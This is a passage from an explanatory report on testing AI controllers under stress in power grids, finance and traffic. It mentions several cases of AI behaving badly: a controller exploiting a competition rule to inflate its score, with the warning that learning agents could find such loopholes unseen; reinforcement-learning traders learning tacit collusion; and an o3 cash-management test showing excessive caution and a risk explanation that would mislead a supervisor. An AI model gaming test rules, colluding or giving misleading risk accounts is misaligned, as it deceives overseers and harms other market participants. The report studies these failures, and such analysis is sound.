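Failures in the 2020 results were unevenly distributed. One track tested agents against an opponent over 24 weeks. The leading agents all failed in nine of those weeks, almost all in winter, when demand is higher. The other track tested agents on different shares of renewable energy. At least one agent completed every scenario at shares of 17% and 22%, and all seven unfinished scenarios had shares of 27% or 32%. The training data covered shares from 10% to 30%, so the 32% scenarios were a mild distribution shift. A buyer should ask for week-by-week results and look at the conditions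 in the weeks when agents failed.

### Measuring robustness and recovery

Survival time alone doesn't show whether an agent struggled. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, set out a fuller list of measures. They define robustness as an agent's ability to keep performing well when disturbed, and resilience as its ability to recover afterwards. They run an agent through the same scenarios with correct and false measurements, then compare the results. The false data change what the agent sees but not the simulated grid, so any extra damage comes from the agent's own decisions.

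| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Survival time | Steps before the grid fails | How close the grid came to failing earlier |
| Reward lost | Total reward with correct data minus total reward with false data | One serious mistake in a long, good run |
| Decisions changed | Steps on which the agent chose a different action because of the false data | Whether the change did any harm |
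| Reward per action | Total reward divided by the number of steps on which the agent acted | Which actions were unnecessary |
| Time to degrade | Steps from the start of the disturbance to the lowest reward | How low the reward fell |
| Time to recover | Steps from the lowest reward to the highest one after it | Whether the highest reward is back to normal |

Reward per action can reveal unnecessary actions that are easy to miss in the total reward. Suppose an agent normally earns 1,000 points with 10 actions, but with faulty sensors it earns 950 points with 19 actions. Its total reward has fallen by only 5%, but its reward per action has halved from 100 points to 50. On a real grid, the unnecessary actions would wear out switches and distract staff.

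The calculation can also give a recovery time for an agent that never returned to normal, such as one whose reward falls from 100 to 40 and then climbs only to 70. Testers should therefore report the reward level reached along with the time. Tjhay and colleagues also measure the area between the two reward curves, which combines the depth and length of a bad period in one number.

### What false data did to one agent

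The study applied these measures to one existing reinforcement-learning agent on a grid with 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The results are averages over 35 episodes, each lasting up to 8,064 steps, or four weeks.

The study simulated faulty sensors with random errors. At each step there was a fixed chance that a new error would set one reading to zero or multiply it by a random factor. Each error lasted half an hour on average. At the highest rate, a new error began at every step, so about six were active at any time. The study also tested two kinds of deliberate deception. One made small misleading changes at every step, and the other used an adversary that had learned by trial and error which false readings did the most damage.

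| False data | Total reward and survival, compared with normal | Decisions changed per 1,000 steps | Steps to degrade | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 20% chance per step | Both above 90% | 6.1 | 479 | 527 |
| Random errors, new one every step | At least one below 90% | 33.7 | 431 | 405 |
| Small misleading changes | Both above 90% | 1.7 | 476 | 467 |
| Learned adversary | Both below 30% | 53.4 | 424 | 518 |

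The agent performed fairly well under random errors, although its reward per action dropped considerably. The learned adversary did far more damage, leaving the agent with less than 30% of its normal reward, even though it changed only about 1.6 times as many decisions as the heaviest random errors did. A few decisions evidently matter much more than the rest, so the number of changed decisions is a poor estimate of damage.

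The recovery times are even less informative on their own. They are similar in every row, at roughly 33 to 44 hours, and the learned adversary has the shortest time to degrade. From those two columns alone, it would seem about as harmful as a faulty sensor. On a separate measure, which compares the state of the grid with its state in the undisturbed run, recovery took 1,057 steps under the learned adversary, more than twice as long as under any other disturbance.

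The random test is the better guide to ordinary faults, but it probably overstates how well the AI would handle them. Its errors were independent of each other and of conditions on the grid, whereas in a real heatwave or communications failure, many readings may go wrong together at the worst time. The adversarial test is closer to a worst case, and an owner can't use it to estimate how likely an attack is. It does show that damaging combinations of false readings exist, and that testers may never find them by adding random noise.

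Both results come from one agent on a very small grid. The paper describes the AI as an assistant whose recommendations a human dispatcher can reject, but in the simulation its choices take effect directly. There are also no agreed thresholds for when an agent is safe enough. Tjhay and colleagues leave setting them to future work with the people who would use the system.

### A runtime shield after a forced outage

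A runtime shield is a separate check that blocks or replaces an AI system's action when it would break a safety limit. It is an attractive idea because the owner doesn't have to trust the agent's training. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, built one for Grid2Op that works as follows:

1. The agent reads the state of the grid and proposes an action.
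2. The shield tries the action on a simulated copy of the grid and calculates the loading of every line one step later.
3. If no line exceeds the limit, the action goes ahead.
4. If any line does, the shield blocks the action and substitutes another.

Malik's main text and appendix describe the shield differently. In the main text, the loading limit is usually 1.0, and the shield looks for the safe action closest to the proposed one. In the appendix, the limit is 0.98 and the shield does nothing instead. The shield's response matters a great deal after an outage, because doing nothing may leave an overloaded line to trip.

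Under normal conditions on the 14-bus grid, an agent without a shield survived an average of 164 of 200 steps. The study then forced a line outage in each of 20 episodes:

| Controller | Average steps survived, out of 200 | Average peak loading | Average interventions by the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without shield | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Agent with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level agent with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

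The shield roughly tripled the agent's survival time, but the average peak loading was still 1.14, above the limit of 1. This contradicts Malik's description of the limit as a hard constraint that holds whatever the agent proposes. A likely reason is that a shield can only choose among the available actions. If an outage has already pushed a line to 1.2 and none of those actions brings it back below 1, every choice breaks the limit.

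The best result in the table may owe little to the shield. The two-level agent, which chooses from a small set of simple switching actions, needed an intervention only about once every four episodes. It might have survived without the shield, but we can't tell because the outage results don't include this agent without one.

The study deserves limited weight for other reasons too. At Grid2Op's usual pace, 200 steps is less than 17 hours, and an agent that often fails within that time on an ordinary day is easy to improve on. All four versions, including the two with no shield, survived every step on a larger grid, so that test couldn't separate good designs from bad ones. The preprint still contains a note to replace its placeholder figures. Even a perfect record in 20 episodes is weak evidence, because a controller that fails in 14% of episodes would survive 20 in a row about 5% of the time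 (0.86^20).

A shield also depends on a forward model, the simulation that predicts what an action will do. In Malik's tests, the prediction came from the same software that ran the test grid, so it was about as accurate as possible. On a real grid, the shield would rely on sensors. Suppose a line with a limit of 100 units carries 95, but a faulty sensor reads 87. If the agent proposes an action that adds 10 units, the shield predicts 97 and approves it, but the line actually carries 105. False data can therefore mislead both the agent and its shield, so a tester should corrupt the inputs of both at once.

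Looking only one step ahead is another weakness, because an overload can seem harmless for five minutes and still trip a line 15 minutes later. While preparing their controller for planned outages, Krame Kadurha and colleagues found that when they ranked network layouts by the loading one step after the outage, they tended to pick layouts that later failed. With a check that looked eight steps (40 minutes) ahead, their controller completed 706 of 764 practice weeks, compared with 688 without it.

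Some designs replace the simulation with a learned check. Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour (2026), in *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance*, train a classifier to predict whether an action will break the network's limits, and a second policy to correct the action if the classifier predicts that it will. They tested this on a simulated local network with 123 buses. The method supports only probabilistic guarantees of safety. Distribution shift can also affect a learned check, which may then fail in the same unfamiliar conditions as the agent it is meant to correct.

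### A controller without a learned decision rule

The controller that Krame Kadurha and colleagues built for the 2026 competition uses simulation to choose its actions as well as to check them. When a line is close to overloading, it collects candidate actions from a library of 907 substation arrangements, a few line disconnections, and an optimisation program that adjusts generators, batteries and renewables. It simulates the next ten minutes under each candidate and scores the result on overloads, wasted renewable energy and redispatch costs. It then carries out the best candidate or a compatible combination. The developers tuned the library and some settings on training data, but the controller doesn't use a trained policy to choose actions.

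On a grid with 118 buses and 186 lines, the controller completed 189 of the 208 weeks in the final test and failed in the other 19, or about one in eleven. The organisers fill the test weeks with sudden outages, so this rate isn't an estimate of how often a real grid would fail. To estimate the yearly risk, an analyst would also need to know how often such weeks occur. The controller was fast enough for five-minute steps, taking less than 0.77 seconds for 99% of its decisions and never more than 10.2 seconds.

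The practice runs give stronger evidence for simulated checks than Malik's 20 episodes do. The researchers removed one component at a time and repeated the same 764 weeks. On its own, an existing optimisation program completed only 70 weeks, fewer than the 152 that a controller completed by doing nothing, and it often specified physically impossible generator changes. Inside the full controller, where each of its proposals had to pass a check in simulation, the same program was the most valuable component, and removing it reduced the number of completed weeks from 706 to 631.

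Learning added little when the researchers used trained models to suggest actions, rank them or choose them directly. The suggestions made no measurable difference, the best ranking model only matched the hand-written formula, and the model that chose actions directly performed worse after training. The researchers note that these results apply to the models they tried, not to learned control in general.

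Similarly, in the 2020 competition, a simple program that simulated a fixed list of 200 switching actions came second on the renewable-energy track, scoring 49.32 against the winning reinforcement-learning agent's 51.06. Reinforcement learning won both tracks, and the margin was larger on the track with an opponent. But Marot and colleagues report that the learned agents also simulated their best options before acting. An owner considering a learned controller should therefore ask how much better it does than simulation with ordinary rules, because the simpler system is easier to inspect.

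### How a rule of the test can inflate a result

Part of the 2026 controller's success came from a loophole in the competition. The opponent can attack 22 lines across three regions, but it cancels an attack if any attackable line in the target region is already disconnected. Krame Kadurha and colleagues therefore kept one carefully chosen line disconnected in each region whenever the grid wasn't heavily loaded.

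In the 764 practice weeks, the controller faced 62 attacks with this trick and 2,378 without it. That 97% cut in sudden outages overstates the benefit, because the number of completed weeks rose only from 679 to 706. The controller completed 60 weeks only with the trick and 33 only without it, so keeping lines open may have done harm in some weeks.

The trick wouldn't work outside the test. A storm can hit a region even when one of its lines is out of service. Disconnecting three healthy lines also uses up spare capacity, which a real attacker could exploit by choosing a different target. The researchers make these points themselves and describe the two attack counts as a measure of exposure, not of how well the controller withstands an attack.

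The same rule can also make sensible behaviour look bad. A simple controller that only reconnected lines faced 3,513 attacks, compared with 1,226 for one that did nothing, because each reconnection allowed the opponent to attack that region again. It completed only 92 weeks, compared with 152 for the controller that did nothing. A grid company relying on this test alone might conclude that it should leave broken lines out of service.

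In this case people found the loophole and published it. A reinforcement-learning agent could find one by itself, and its developers might see only a rising score. Testers can check for this by recording how many outages each controller faced. They can also run a second test with a fixed list of outages that happen whatever the controller does. If the controller's advantage disappears in the second test, it probably came from avoiding outages in the first.

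Small samples can mislead in a similar way. The researchers compared a new set of lines to keep open with an old one. On ten scenarios, the new set beat the old one by 16.5 points. Using it on all 208 validation weeks raised the score by only 0.78 points, which could easily be chance. When they compared the sets again in the final phase, the new one scored 4.2 points lower. Repeated tuning against the same scenarios is another risk. In 2020, one team lost ten points when the organisers moved from the validation weeks to new ones.

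### Tests of language-model agents

In these tests, language models have mostly been used to help other programs. In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use one to improve a reinforcement-learning agent's training examples. When the agent makes an unsafe or poor choice during training, the language model suggests a better switching action, which a simulator checks before it is added to the training data. On grids with 36 and 118 buses, the resulting agent kept the grids running longer and broke fewer limits than comparable agents. This is evidence that a language model can help to train a controller, but not that one could safely run a grid. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2025) also combines a language model with reinforcement learning, and uses the grids from the 2020 and 2022 competitions.

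The language-model agents that operators already use, such as CAISO's for reviewing outage requests, do a different job. A more relevant test for them would be whether they set up an engineering study correctly and notice a dangerous result. Benchmarks of this kind appeared in 2026. *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (2026) cites two, PowerAgentBench-SS and PFBench, which cover power-flow and other steady-state studies. Such studies calculate the power flows in a grid that has settled.

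*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), a review of a competition for agents that manage industrial equipment, warns that a bad metric can reward superficial changes to prompts and leave the harder problems unmeasured. If only 1 in 1,000 outage requests is dangerous, an agent that approves them all is right 99.9% of the time. The share of dangerous requests the agent misses would therefore be a more useful score than the share of all requests it handles correctly.

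### What these simulators would have missed in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025 the power grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel. The panel blamed a combination of factors, including oscillations, weaknesses in voltage control and the disconnection of generators. It did not attribute the blackout to AI. The blackout is still a good check on the simulators because it shows how a real grid failed and how quickly.

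POWER magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence from the report:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 and 12:19–12:22 | Power swung back and forth across the grid; operators calmed the swings, but their measures pushed voltages up |
| From 12:32:00 | Voltages rose further as large renewable plants cut output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation |
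| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lost 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts of wind and solar disconnected |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected |

An agent that acts every five minutes might have observed the grid at 12:30, when the power was still on, and next at 12:35, after the grid had collapsed. The faster of the two oscillations repeated about every 1.6 seconds, so nearly 190 swings would fit between two steps. Shorter steps alone wouldn't solve the problem, because Grid2Op calculates power flows after the grid has settled, and the swings happen before that. To reproduce them, a tester needs a dynamic simulation, which follows voltages and generator speeds from moment to moment.

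In the competitions, lines trip because they carry too much current, whereas in Spain, generators disconnected because the voltage was too high. Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without delivering energy. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Many renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so when their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. That made more plants disconnect, which raised the voltage again.

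Grid2Op calculates voltages, and Zhang and colleagues penalise their agent when these leave the permitted range. But the competition controllers switch lines, change generators' output, curtail renewables and use batteries, none of which adjusts reactive power directly. A shield that checks only line loading would also miss voltage problems. To calm the oscillations, operators had reduced exports and reconnected lines. Both steps would usually lower line loading, so such a shield would probably have allowed them while the voltage rose.

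Real equipment also behaved less predictably than simulated equipment. According to El HuffPost's *Fin de la investigación europea del apagón*, a Spanish news report on the findings, some conventional power stations provided too little reactive power, and less than 75% of the grid operator's requests were met at the most critical moments. Many renewable plants disconnected before the voltage reached the maximum. A controller trained only with generators that always follow instructions won't have learned what to do when one doesn't. Testers could add this to a simulator fairly easily by making some generators respond late, weakly or not at all.

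Agents in the 2020 competition saw the complete state of the grid at every step. Spain and Portugal had so few sensors of the right kind that even investigators of the 2025 blackout couldn't fully reconstruct the oscillations, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Testers couldn't have worked out what to simulate from past failures, either. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the event as the first blackout in continental Europe's grid to involve a cascade of generator disconnections together with rising voltage.

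Some grid control may still be better automated. El HuffPost also reports that Spain's grid operator lost time because its staff connected and disconnected voltage-control equipment by hand. Faster automatic control might have helped, but a conventional controller with a fixed rule could provide it, and engineers can test that more easily than a learned one.

Restarting the grid needs a separate test. Parts of Spain were without power for as long as 16 hours, and staff had to rebuild the system in stages. Spain's competition regulator has since warned that nobody has ever fully tested the restoration process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). An AI can't practise restoration in Grid2Op, because a scenario ends when the grid fails.

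## Testing AI in markets, banks and payment systems under stress

Traders and banks, unlike power lines, change their plans when an AI system acts. A financial stress test therefore has to cover their reactions and how the system responds to them.

In most conventional stress tests, a supervisor gives every bank the same scenario, such as a deep recession, and each bank calculates its losses as if its own response had no effect on anyone else. Britain has started to test the financial system as a whole. The Bank of England's current exercise follows a shock through private markets to asset managers, investors and banks, and is only the second of its kind in the country, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

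### How one sale triggers the next

Suppose five funds hold the same share, priced at 100. Each fund sells its whole holding once the price falls to 95 or below, and each sale lowers the price by 3. Bad news then lowers the price to 95. A tester who examines only one fund will see it sell and the price end at 92. But all five funds sell, in what economists call a fire sale, so the price ends at 80. The news caused 5 points of the fall and the selling rule caused the other 15.

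Now suppose the funds have different limits: 95, 91, 87, 83 and 79.

| Price after the news | Final price, all limits at 95 | Final price, different limits |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 95 | 80 | 92 |
| 94 | 79 | 88 |
| 93 | 78 | 84 |
| 92 | 77 | 80 |
| 91 | 76 | 76 |

With the shared limit, news that causes a 4-point fall does no further harm, but news that causes a 5-point fall leads to a total fall of 20 points. A tester who tried only the smaller shock would pass all five funds. With different limits, each extra point of bad news adds 4 points to the fall, so the danger appears gradually. Different limits lose this advantage once the news is bad enough to trigger every fund.

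Different limits can also make things worse. If the five funds' limits are 99, 97, 95, 93 and 91, the average is still 95, but a one-point fall to 99 makes the first fund sell. Its sale takes the price to 96, which triggers the second fund, and the selling continues until all five have sold and the price is 84. With the shared limit of 95, none of them would have sold. The limits are 2 points apart and each sale lowers the price by 3, so each sale triggers the next. A tester therefore needs to know how far apart the firms' limits are and how far each sale moves the price. Sales move the price further in a crisis, because buyers stay away.

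Forced selling can amplify a market fall without any AI. A leveraged exchange-traded fund, for instance, promises investors twice the daily return on a group of shares. With $100 million of investors' money, it holds $200 million of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, the holding shrinks to $180 million and the investors' money to $80 million. To bring the holding back to twice the investors' money, or $160 million, the fund has to sell $20 million of shares into a falling market. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) cites recent turbulence in South Korea as evidence that such funds can amplify a fall.

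### The flash crash of 2010

The best-documented case of automated selling triggering more selling was on 6 May 2010. The two main US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described it in their joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2:32 pm a large fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, even though few traders were willing to hold the contracts. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded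 more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

Share indices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly after a brief trading pause. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices that differed by at least 60% from the securities' values moments earlier. The official account is incomplete. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that they said had contributed to the crash.

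The same feedback between trades and prices applies to AI trading. A learned system that treats high volume as a sign of willing buyers could make the same mistake, and engineers would find this harder to spot in advance than a written 9% rule. But a learned system might also detect unusual price movements and stop selling, which the 2010 program could not do. Today's language models take seconds to decide, so they are more likely to be involved in a sell-off over minutes or hours than in one over milliseconds.

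### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital's loss in August 2012 came from a botched software update. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the company, a technician installed new code on only seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers. The eighth still contained an old, unused function, and a signal meant for the new code switched it on. The old function kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when a customer's order was complete.

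In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The company lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, its computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails weren't set up as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff later tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too.

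A bank that runs an AI model on many servers can make the same mistake as Knight, for example by leaving an old version of the model on one of them. Its tests should therefore include a half-finished update and an attempt to undo it while orders are coming in. Knight's case provides little evidence about market-wide risk, since most of the damage fell on Knight.

### Trading programs that learn to stop competing

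Learning agents can also affect a market without any fault in the software. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market in which several reinforcement-learning agents have private information about an asset's value. An agent that trades heavily earns more at first, but its orders move the price and reveal what it knows. The agents all earn more if they all hold back. They learned to do this and kept their profits above the competitive level, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

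The study found two ways this can happen. In the first, the agents learn a kind of punishment. When the price suggests that one of them has traded too heavily, the others trade heavily too, and everyone's profits fall for a while. This works only if prices are steady enough to reveal which agent traded too heavily.

The second way comes from a flaw in how the agents learn. Suppose an agent trades heavily and loses money because of a random price move. It lowers its estimate of how profitable heavy trading is and stops trying it, so it never finds out that the loss was bad luck. If the agents all use similar learning methods, they pick up the same bias. This can happen even in noisy markets.

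The agents were simple programs that could practise for a very long time in an unchanging market, which real traders can't do. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*, a 2026 paper, studies neural-network agents instead, which have to trade a large block of shares at the lowest cost. Collusion usually harms other investors, but it doesn't necessarily make a fire sale worse and might even help, because two funds that have learned to hold back will push the price down more slowly than two that race to sell first.

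### Language models as traders and depositors

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a US Federal Reserve paper, tests whether language models follow the crowd by repeating an experiment that earlier researchers had run with finance professionals. Participants take turns to trade one asset. Each receives a private clue about its value and can see what earlier participants did. The price adjusts after every trade, so in the basic version a rational trader should follow the clue and ignore the crowd.

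The language models relied on their own clues more often than the human professionals, who sometimes ignored theirs. But in a variation where following the crowd was profitable, telling the models to maximise profit could lead them to follow it.

The experiment is evidence that AI traders may copy each other less than people do, but it doesn't show whether they would all sell at once. Each participant received a separate clue. In a real crisis, a hundred firms might give the same news to the same model, get the same answer and all sell together without copying each other.

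Another study supports the hope that AI traders with different objectives will trade differently. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Lopez-Lira built a simulated stock market and told language-model agents to act as different types of investor. Some looked for underpriced shares, some followed price trends, and others offered to buy and sell throughout. The agents largely followed their instructions, but the market still produced bubbles in some runs, and Lopez-Lira warns that similar prompts could lead to similar trades.

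A buyer can reduce the fall in price. In the example of the five funds with a limit of 95, if one fund buys at 95 instead of selling, and this raises the price by 3, the price ends at 86 instead of 80. But that fund needs cash and permission to use it. If its own risk limits forbid buying in a falling market, having a different objective from the other funds won't help.

Different instructions may also produce less variety than a firm expects. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees brought in books to give away, and agents running on Claude bartered for them. Anthropic then repeated each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected the agents' negotiating results more than the instructions did. Swapping books is very different from selling bonds in a panic, but the result is a reason to test whether agents with different instructions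 will act differently. Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found with exam questions.

Some simulations instead use language models to imitate people. FreedomIntelligence's *TwinMarket Financial AI Simulation* gives its artificial investors human weaknesses such as overconfidence and tests whether the resulting market resembles a real one. Kazinnik's *Bank Run, Interrupted* (2023) asks a language model how depositors with different backgrounds would respond to news about their bank. Such studies may help a bank plan what to tell its customers, but they don't show what would happen if customers let AI agents move their savings whenever another bank looked safer.

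### An AI cash manager in a payment system

Banks settle large payments with each other through systems such as CHAPS in Britain. Each payment goes through individually, using money the banks hold at the central bank. Holding enough to make every payment at once is expensive, so cash managers often delay some payments until others come in.

Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, tested whether OpenAI's o3 model could do this job. They gave it no special training and described three situations in ordinary language:

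| Situation | The model's usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| It has $10, owes two payments of $1, and may soon have to make an urgent payment of $10 | Delay both small payments | 10 of 10 |
| It has $10, owes $1 and $2, has a 90% chance of receiving $2 now and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next | Pay only the $1 | 9 of 10 |
| It must choose how much money to set aside for three periods of uncertain payments | Set aside $5 | 8 of 10 |

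The answers changed little when the researchers changed the wording or replaced dollars with billions of dollars. They conclude that general-purpose models could automate routine cash management. But the last column measures how consistent the answers were, so it doesn't show whether they were correct.

In the second situation, paying the $2 would have been no more likely to leave the bank short than paying $1. If the expected $2 arrives, the bank has enough for the urgent $10 payment either way. If it doesn't arrive, the bank is short either way, though by $1 more after the larger payment. The chance of a shortage is therefore 5% in both cases (0.1 × 0.5). Aldasoro and Desai also say that the model's choice, which it made in nine runs out of ten, was not fully optimal.

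The third answer was sensible but came with a bad estimate of the risk. The model's reasoning mentioned a probability of 0.00045 that the bank would need to borrow if both incoming payments failed. In fact, one failure is enough to leave the bank $5 short when the urgent payment is due. Each incoming payment has a 99% chance of arriving and the urgent payment has a 90% chance of being needed, so the probability of a shortage is

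0.9 × (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.018

That is about 40 times the model's figure. Setting aside another $5 would still have cost more than it was worth, so the mistake did no harm here. But the model's explanation would have badly misled a supervisor who relied on it to judge the bank's risk.

The model was also very cautious. In the first situation, it delayed the small payments in all ten runs even when the chance of an urgent payment was 1%, and in seven of ten when the chance was 0.1%. Such caution can protect one bank while harming the system. Suppose bank A owes $1 to bank B, B owes $1 to C, and C owes $1 to A. Each has $10 and wants to keep all of it for a possible urgent payment. If all three wait, nobody gets paid, although each bank would still have had $10 after all three payments.

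The study had only one agent and no other banks that could react to its delays, so it couldn't detect this problem. It leaves interaction between agents to future work and omits the rules and costs of any particular payment system. A bank that wants to use such an agent should run many copies together and measure how many payments settle by the end of the day.

### Why Danielsson and Uthemann expect faster crises

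Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann have developed the best-known argument that AI could make financial crises worse. Danielsson's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), explain the argument, drawing on their joint papers.

The argument starts from the idea that financial firms try to make a profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and try to survive on the remaining day. When a shock hits, a firm must decide whether to run, by selling assets and withdrawing funding, or to stay. If a crisis is coming, the first to sell gets the best prices. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved early and lost little, while Credit Suisse was slow and lost $5.5 billion.

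Some invented numbers show why a sensible firm may run even when a crisis is unlikely. Suppose that staying through a crisis costs $100 million, running when there is no crisis costs $5 million, and the other two outcomes cost nothing. If *p* is the probability of a crisis, running is cheaper when

100*p* > 5(1 − *p*), or *p* > 4.8%

A firm whose AI estimates the chance at 6% should therefore run. If every firm uses the same model, they all get 6%, run, and cause the crisis that each thought unlikely. If half of them use another model that estimates the chance at 3%, that half will stay, and the crisis may not happen.

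Danielsson thinks firms will mostly end up using the same few models, because only a handful of companies can afford to build the best ones. The systems could also coordinate without exchanging messages. When one withdraws money, prices move, and the others take the move as a signal to withdraw too. If they keep learning from such episodes, they can train one another without anyone having designed them to.

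Danielsson argues that AI's speed makes this worse because central banks still respond at human speed. In the example, suppose emergency loans could arrive quickly enough to cut the cost of staying from $100 million to $20 million. A firm would then run only if it put the chance of a crisis above 20%. If its AI predicts that help won't arrive in time, the firm has more reason to run. Danielsson concludes that crises could take minutes or hours instead of days or weeks.

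Nobody has observed a crisis of this kind, and his figures for its speed are his own judgement. Some of the acceleration has already happened. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and the bank expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day, according to the Federal Reserve's review of its failure. They used phones and online banking. AI could remove the time people still take to read the news and decide, but it can't change when payment systems close.

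Danielsson accepts that AI could also calm a market faster than people would, because systems that assess a shock as small may hold their assets or buy more. The main uncertainty is therefore which outcome the systems would predict from each other's behaviour. He thinks shared models make the bad outcome more likely. He also argues that AI will be least reliable in a crisis, much like a demand forecast in a record heatwave, and that people will by then trust it because it has performed well on ordinary days. This second argument is stronger because it holds even if firms use different models.

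### What financial authorities currently think

The authorities agree that AI could make traders act alike, but that it probably has little such effect yet. In April 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said the evidence didn't suggest that firms were using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole financial system, but that the risk could grow quickly. By November it was more worried about AI agents in general, citing recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control agents, alone or in groups. It still considered their use in the most important financial functions limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It also warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each agent worked as intended.

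In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and governor of the Bank of England, called cyber risk the most immediate concern from the newest AI models, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). The FSB has little information about herding, in which firms' trades become more alike. In its 2025 survey, only a few authorities collected data on whether AI was causing this.

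The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gave more weight to the benefits in its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024. It expected AI to improve risk management and make trading easier in normal times, but to make markets faster and more volatile under stress. Actively managed exchange-traded share funds typically replace their holdings less than once a year, while those that use AI do so about once a month. This shows that funds using AI could react quickly, but not that they would all react in the same way.

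The European Central Bank argued in a May 2024 article in its *Financial Stability Review* that the danger depends on how widely firms use AI and how few suppliers they rely on. It considered that herding could increase if AI use was widespread and suppliers were few. The IMF and European assessments came out before AI agents were common in finance, which may partly explain their milder tone.

News reports often mix these concerns with a different one, the high share prices of AI companies. Those shares fell sharply after the US midterm elections in November 2026, and the Bank of England says hedge funds made the fall worse by selling to reduce their debts. This fire sale of AI shares is not evidence that AI traders caused a fire sale.

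### Whether anyone has run an AI stress test

No authority appears to have published a stress test of how financial firms' own AI systems would behave in a crisis. British MPs on the Treasury Committee called for AI-specific tests. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) replied that the Bank was analysing AI scenarios, adding them to cyber and operational tests, and working on simulations of herding, but she did not promise the tests the MPs had asked for.

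In the scenario for the Bank's current system-wide exercise, the value of AI companies falls and AI development slows. This tests the effect on investors in AI, but a bank could pass without revealing how its own AI would trade. Claims Journal reported in October 2026, citing people familiar with the discussions, that the Bank was considering turmoil caused by AI as one option for the next exercise but had not decided.

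*Project Logos* (2026) is the closest thing to a test of AI behaviour. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, launched it in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project puts language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market and compares them with managers that follow fixed rules, to find out what makes their decisions more or less alike. It covers only investment allocation, so it won't show how AI would handle a bank run or a payment failure.

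A firm can replay the prices and news of a bad day, such as 16 March 2020, during the Covid panic, and record what its AI would have bought and sold each minute. It can then lower the simulated price after each sale and let the AI react to the new price. It can also add copies of the AI to see what would happen if rivals used it too. The firm should repeat the test with a payment system out of action, since Danielsson argues that an outage that is only expensive on a calm day can deepen a crisis already under way.

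It is hardest to choose how many copies of the model to add. Testing with one copy repeats the mistake of examining a single fund by itself, while testing with hundreds may show a crash that could never happen because most rivals use something else. A firm can't know which models its competitors use, so it should report results for several assumed shares of the market that use the same model, such as 10%, 30% and 60%. A supervisor could ask every firm which models it uses and replace the assumed share with a real figure.

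## Testing AI in road, rail and air traffic when other systems fail

Tests of self-driving cars mostly cover nearby hazards, such as a swerving cyclist or a child running into the road. But a car may also depend on a mobile network, a charging depot and remote staff who assist it. A power cut can deprive every car in a city of several of these at once. As with trading programs, a test of one car can miss what happens when hundreds react to the same event.

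### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of Waymo's driverless taxis spent some time in the affected area. Waymo had programmed them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In uncertain cases, a car could request confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to go, and it waited until someone answered.

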